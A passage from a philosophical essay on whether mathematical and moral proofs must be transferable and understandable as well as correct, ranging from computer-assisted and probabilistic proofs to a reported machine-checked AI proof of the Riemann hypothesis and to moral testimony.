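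The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result meant changing the concept of proof. As Secco and Pereira (2017) explain in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, he thought people expected a proof to be convincing, surveyable, and expressible in a formal language. Nobody could survey all of Appel and Haken's calculations. Mathematicians had to trust a computer, much as scientists trust an experiment, so Tymoczko concluded that they knew the theorem only through experience.

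Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's argument doesn't become a different kind of argument because I can't follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought that all long calculations rest partly on experience, whether a person or a computer does them. Dag Prawitz sided with Tymoczko about the four-color theorem but added that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's. When Haken's son described the proof at Berkeley, listeners over 40 doubted that a computer proof could be correct, while those under 40 doubted 700 pages of hand calculations.

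Proof-checking software sometimes fails. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) describe bugs that let Lean accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture about whole numbers. A separate checking program also missed the error.

A proof assistant has checked the four-colour theorem, as Gonthier describes in *Formal Proof*, so there is much less reason to doubt it. But more checking doesn't address another complaint, made in *On the Four Color Problem*, that the proof doesn't explain why the answer is four. The proof works through a long list of cases and reaches a separate contradiction in each.

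### Fallis on proofs that rely on chance

Some methods are even less like traditional proofs. In 1980 Michael Rabin published a quick test for prime numbers. If a number n is composite, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers are "witnesses", which have an easily checked property that proves n composite. So if n is composite and someone picks 20 smaller numbers at random, the chance that none of them is a witness is less than one in a trillion.

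Mathematicians use Rabin's test to find primes for encryption, but they don't accept it as proof that a number n is prime. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, looked for a good reason for this and didn't find one. Mathematicians do accept a proof that consists of dividing n by every number up to its square root, but this takes so many more calculations that a mistake can be more likely than Rabin's test passing a number that isn't prime. For example, if n is the product of two different ten-digit primes, only one of billions of divisions will reveal it, and a mistake in that one would make n look prime.

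Fallis also rejects the suggestion that mathematicians insist on understanding. They accept dividing a number by every possible factor as a proof that it is prime, even though this doesn't give much insight into why it is prime. They also can't always find the errors in traditional proofs by reading them carefully. Two groups of topologists once claimed to have proved results that contradicted each other, and mathematicians who went through both proofs couldn't find a mistake in either.

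### Easwaran on trusting the author

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, proposed a reason that Fallis had missed. A proof is "transferable" if a relevant expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps, without having to trust the author.

Rabin's test doesn't produce proofs of this kind. For example, 91 is composite, but 18 of the 90 smaller numbers aren't witnesses, including 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17. Someone who picked five numbers at random would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of missing every witness. But an author who wanted to pass 91 off as prime could choose those five deliberately and publish the calculations. Readers could check every line and still not know whether to be convinced, because that depends on how the author picked the numbers.

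Everyone could agree to take the numbers from a fixed list, such as the digits of π. An author with some freedom to choose n could then search for a composite number that passes the test with those numbers.

Easwaran describes transferability as a social virtue, since mathematicians working alone wouldn't need it. If authors publish only transferable proofs, others can recheck them whenever standards change, and nobody needs special authority. Easwaran doesn't claim that these benefits justify giving up useful results. Scientists manage without transferability because, although they can't confirm from a paper that an experiment went as reported, they can repeat the experiment.

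Jackson (2009) replied in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that randomised arguments meet any suitable definition of transferability. Fallis later accepted that the goals of the whole community matter, but denied in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability explains why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely. A reader can always run Rabin's test again with new random numbers. Easwaran answers that the reader would then have a different proof from the author's. That seems right, but the difference may not matter much when the test takes less than a second.

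### What a recording leaves out

Merlin's answers about the two networks convinced Arthur but gave him nothing to pass on. A simpler example shows why. Suppose Merlin has a red ball and a green ball, and Arthur is colour-blind and can't tell them apart. Arthur shows Merlin one ball, puts both behind his back, and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He then shows a ball again, and Merlin says whether Arthur swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Merlin could only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

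Arthur now has excellent evidence that the colours differ. But if he sends a recording to a friend who is also colour-blind, the friend has no reason to be convinced. Arthur and Merlin could have made the same recording with two identical balls by agreeing on the swaps beforehand. Arthur knows he chose at random and kept his choices secret, but the recording doesn't show this. The recording would be better evidence if it also showed Arthur tossing a coin where Merlin couldn't see it.

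The record of a debate that Alice wins has much the same defect, since readers must trust that Bob was able to win and tried to. Alice and Bob could have rehearsed the whole exchange. *Deductive proofs* (2012), a blog post about Easwaran's paper, links transferability to a deductive proof's "built-in opponent". This could mean that every step of a proof must survive any objection, including the reader's own. The record of a debate contains only the objections Bob happened to make.

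Alice could fix this by writing down a successful answer to everything Bob might say. In a debate with six turns and ten possible statements at each, Bob speaks three times, so she would have to cover 10³ = 1,000 sequences of objections. With 20 turns there would be 10 billion. Holding a debate avoids this work, but the reader then has to trust Bob.

A record can be more useful when Bob wins. If he defeated Alice with a clear counterexample, readers can check it themselves and ignore how the debate went. Easwaran thinks that Gettier's paper is as transferable as any proof in mathematics for this reason. Gettier's premise is that Smith doesn't know, and readers who share that judgement don't have to trust Gettier. But a survey about such cases has the premise that most people say Smith doesn't know, so its readers have to trust the researchers' report of what people said.

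### A proof that nobody understands

Even a transferable proof may not give anyone much understanding. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper to explain it. Several proof checkers had confirmed it by the next day, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore 2026) quotes two leading Lean organisations as having "full confidence" in it. Yet *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

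Easwaran treats computer proofs as borderline cases of transferability, since readers can check any part of the reasoning but have to leave the rest to a machine. Reading Alpöge's proof at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years, and the reader might still have no idea why it works.

Some mathematicians and philosophers don't think assurance without understanding is enough. Tao writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that a proof no human can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want a proof to be something people can share, follow and learn from. DeMillo and Lipton argue that an unreadable machine proof conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified".

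Yehuda Rav imagined the extreme case in 1999, an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would end mathematics, because mathematicians invent most of their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson discuss Rav's oracle in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) and conclude that correctness isn't enough to make a proof valuable. They also think an incorrect proof can be valuable, since some flawed proofs have taught mathematicians a great deal.

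None of this is a reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis, and understanding may come later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) is about an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, which human experts have managed to understand.

Understanding can also help people notice that they have proved the wrong thing. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow space in it gives 4. Euler had not thought of such shapes, and mathematicians argued for about a century over which solids the formula covers. A proof assistant could verify the formula under a definition of a solid narrow enough to exclude every such exception, but people would still have to decide whether that was the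 definition they wanted.

### Hills on moral testimony

The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that people have special reasons to want understanding in ethics. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. The friend is reliable, so Eleanor believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says that Eleanor doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding why involves abilities such as explaining the reasons in one's own words and working out what to think about similar cases.

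Hills thinks these abilities matter because people should do the right thing for the right reasons, and should be able to justify their actions to others. A certificate would leave Eleanor in much the same position as her friend's word did, unless she could learn the reasons from it.

Suppose a scientist stops using pigs in her research because a sound certificate shows that this is wrong. She can't tell whether the same goes for fish, or for pigs under anaesthetic. More certificates could answer those questions, but only if she thought to ask them. She could also tell a patient who was hoping for a treatment from her research little more than that the claim had passed a check.

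The same problem arises outside ethics. A bare certificate that people have free will wouldn't explain what free will is or show whether it justifies punishing anyone. Someone who studies the question to understand human action would still have nearly all their work to do.

### When someone has to act

But the pigs benefit if the scientist stops, whether or not she can explain why. In 1999, Karen Jones gave the example of a man who is bad at recognising sexism in people who apply to live in his shared house. The women he lives with are better at it, and he would do well to trust them. Paulina Sliwa argued in 2012 that relying on moral testimony is not wrong in itself, and that people often ask for moral advice when they are unsure what to do.

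High stakes can strengthen the argument for accepting assurance without understanding. Suppose a hospital committee decides 70 out of 100 difficult cases correctly on its own, and a checker would decide 95 correctly. Following the checker would mean 25 fewer wrong decisions about patients. A committee that refused because it didn't understand the checker's reasons would be putting its own moral understanding ahead of those patients. It could follow the checker now and try to understand the reasons afterwards.

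It is hard to know whether the checker is right 95% of the time. Patients can reasonably take a medicine without understanding how it works, because researchers have counted how many people recovered. Nobody can count correct answers to moral questions in the same way. When the evidence that a checker is reliable is weak, examining its reasons is one of the few ways to catch its mistakes, so even someone who cares only about getting the right answer should want to understand those reasons.

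Understanding matters less when a certificate only has to show that a theory's axioms contradict one another. If several independent proof checkers confirm the contradiction, a philosopher can sensibly stop relying on those axioms even without following the derivation.

Other people may also need to be convinced. A politician might question an AI system for weeks and become rightly certain that experiments on pigs should be illegal. Like Arthur, she might have nothing to show voters except a record that someone could have faked. Voters would have to trust her or do the questioning themselves. With an argument like Gettier's, they could judge the case in a few minutes.
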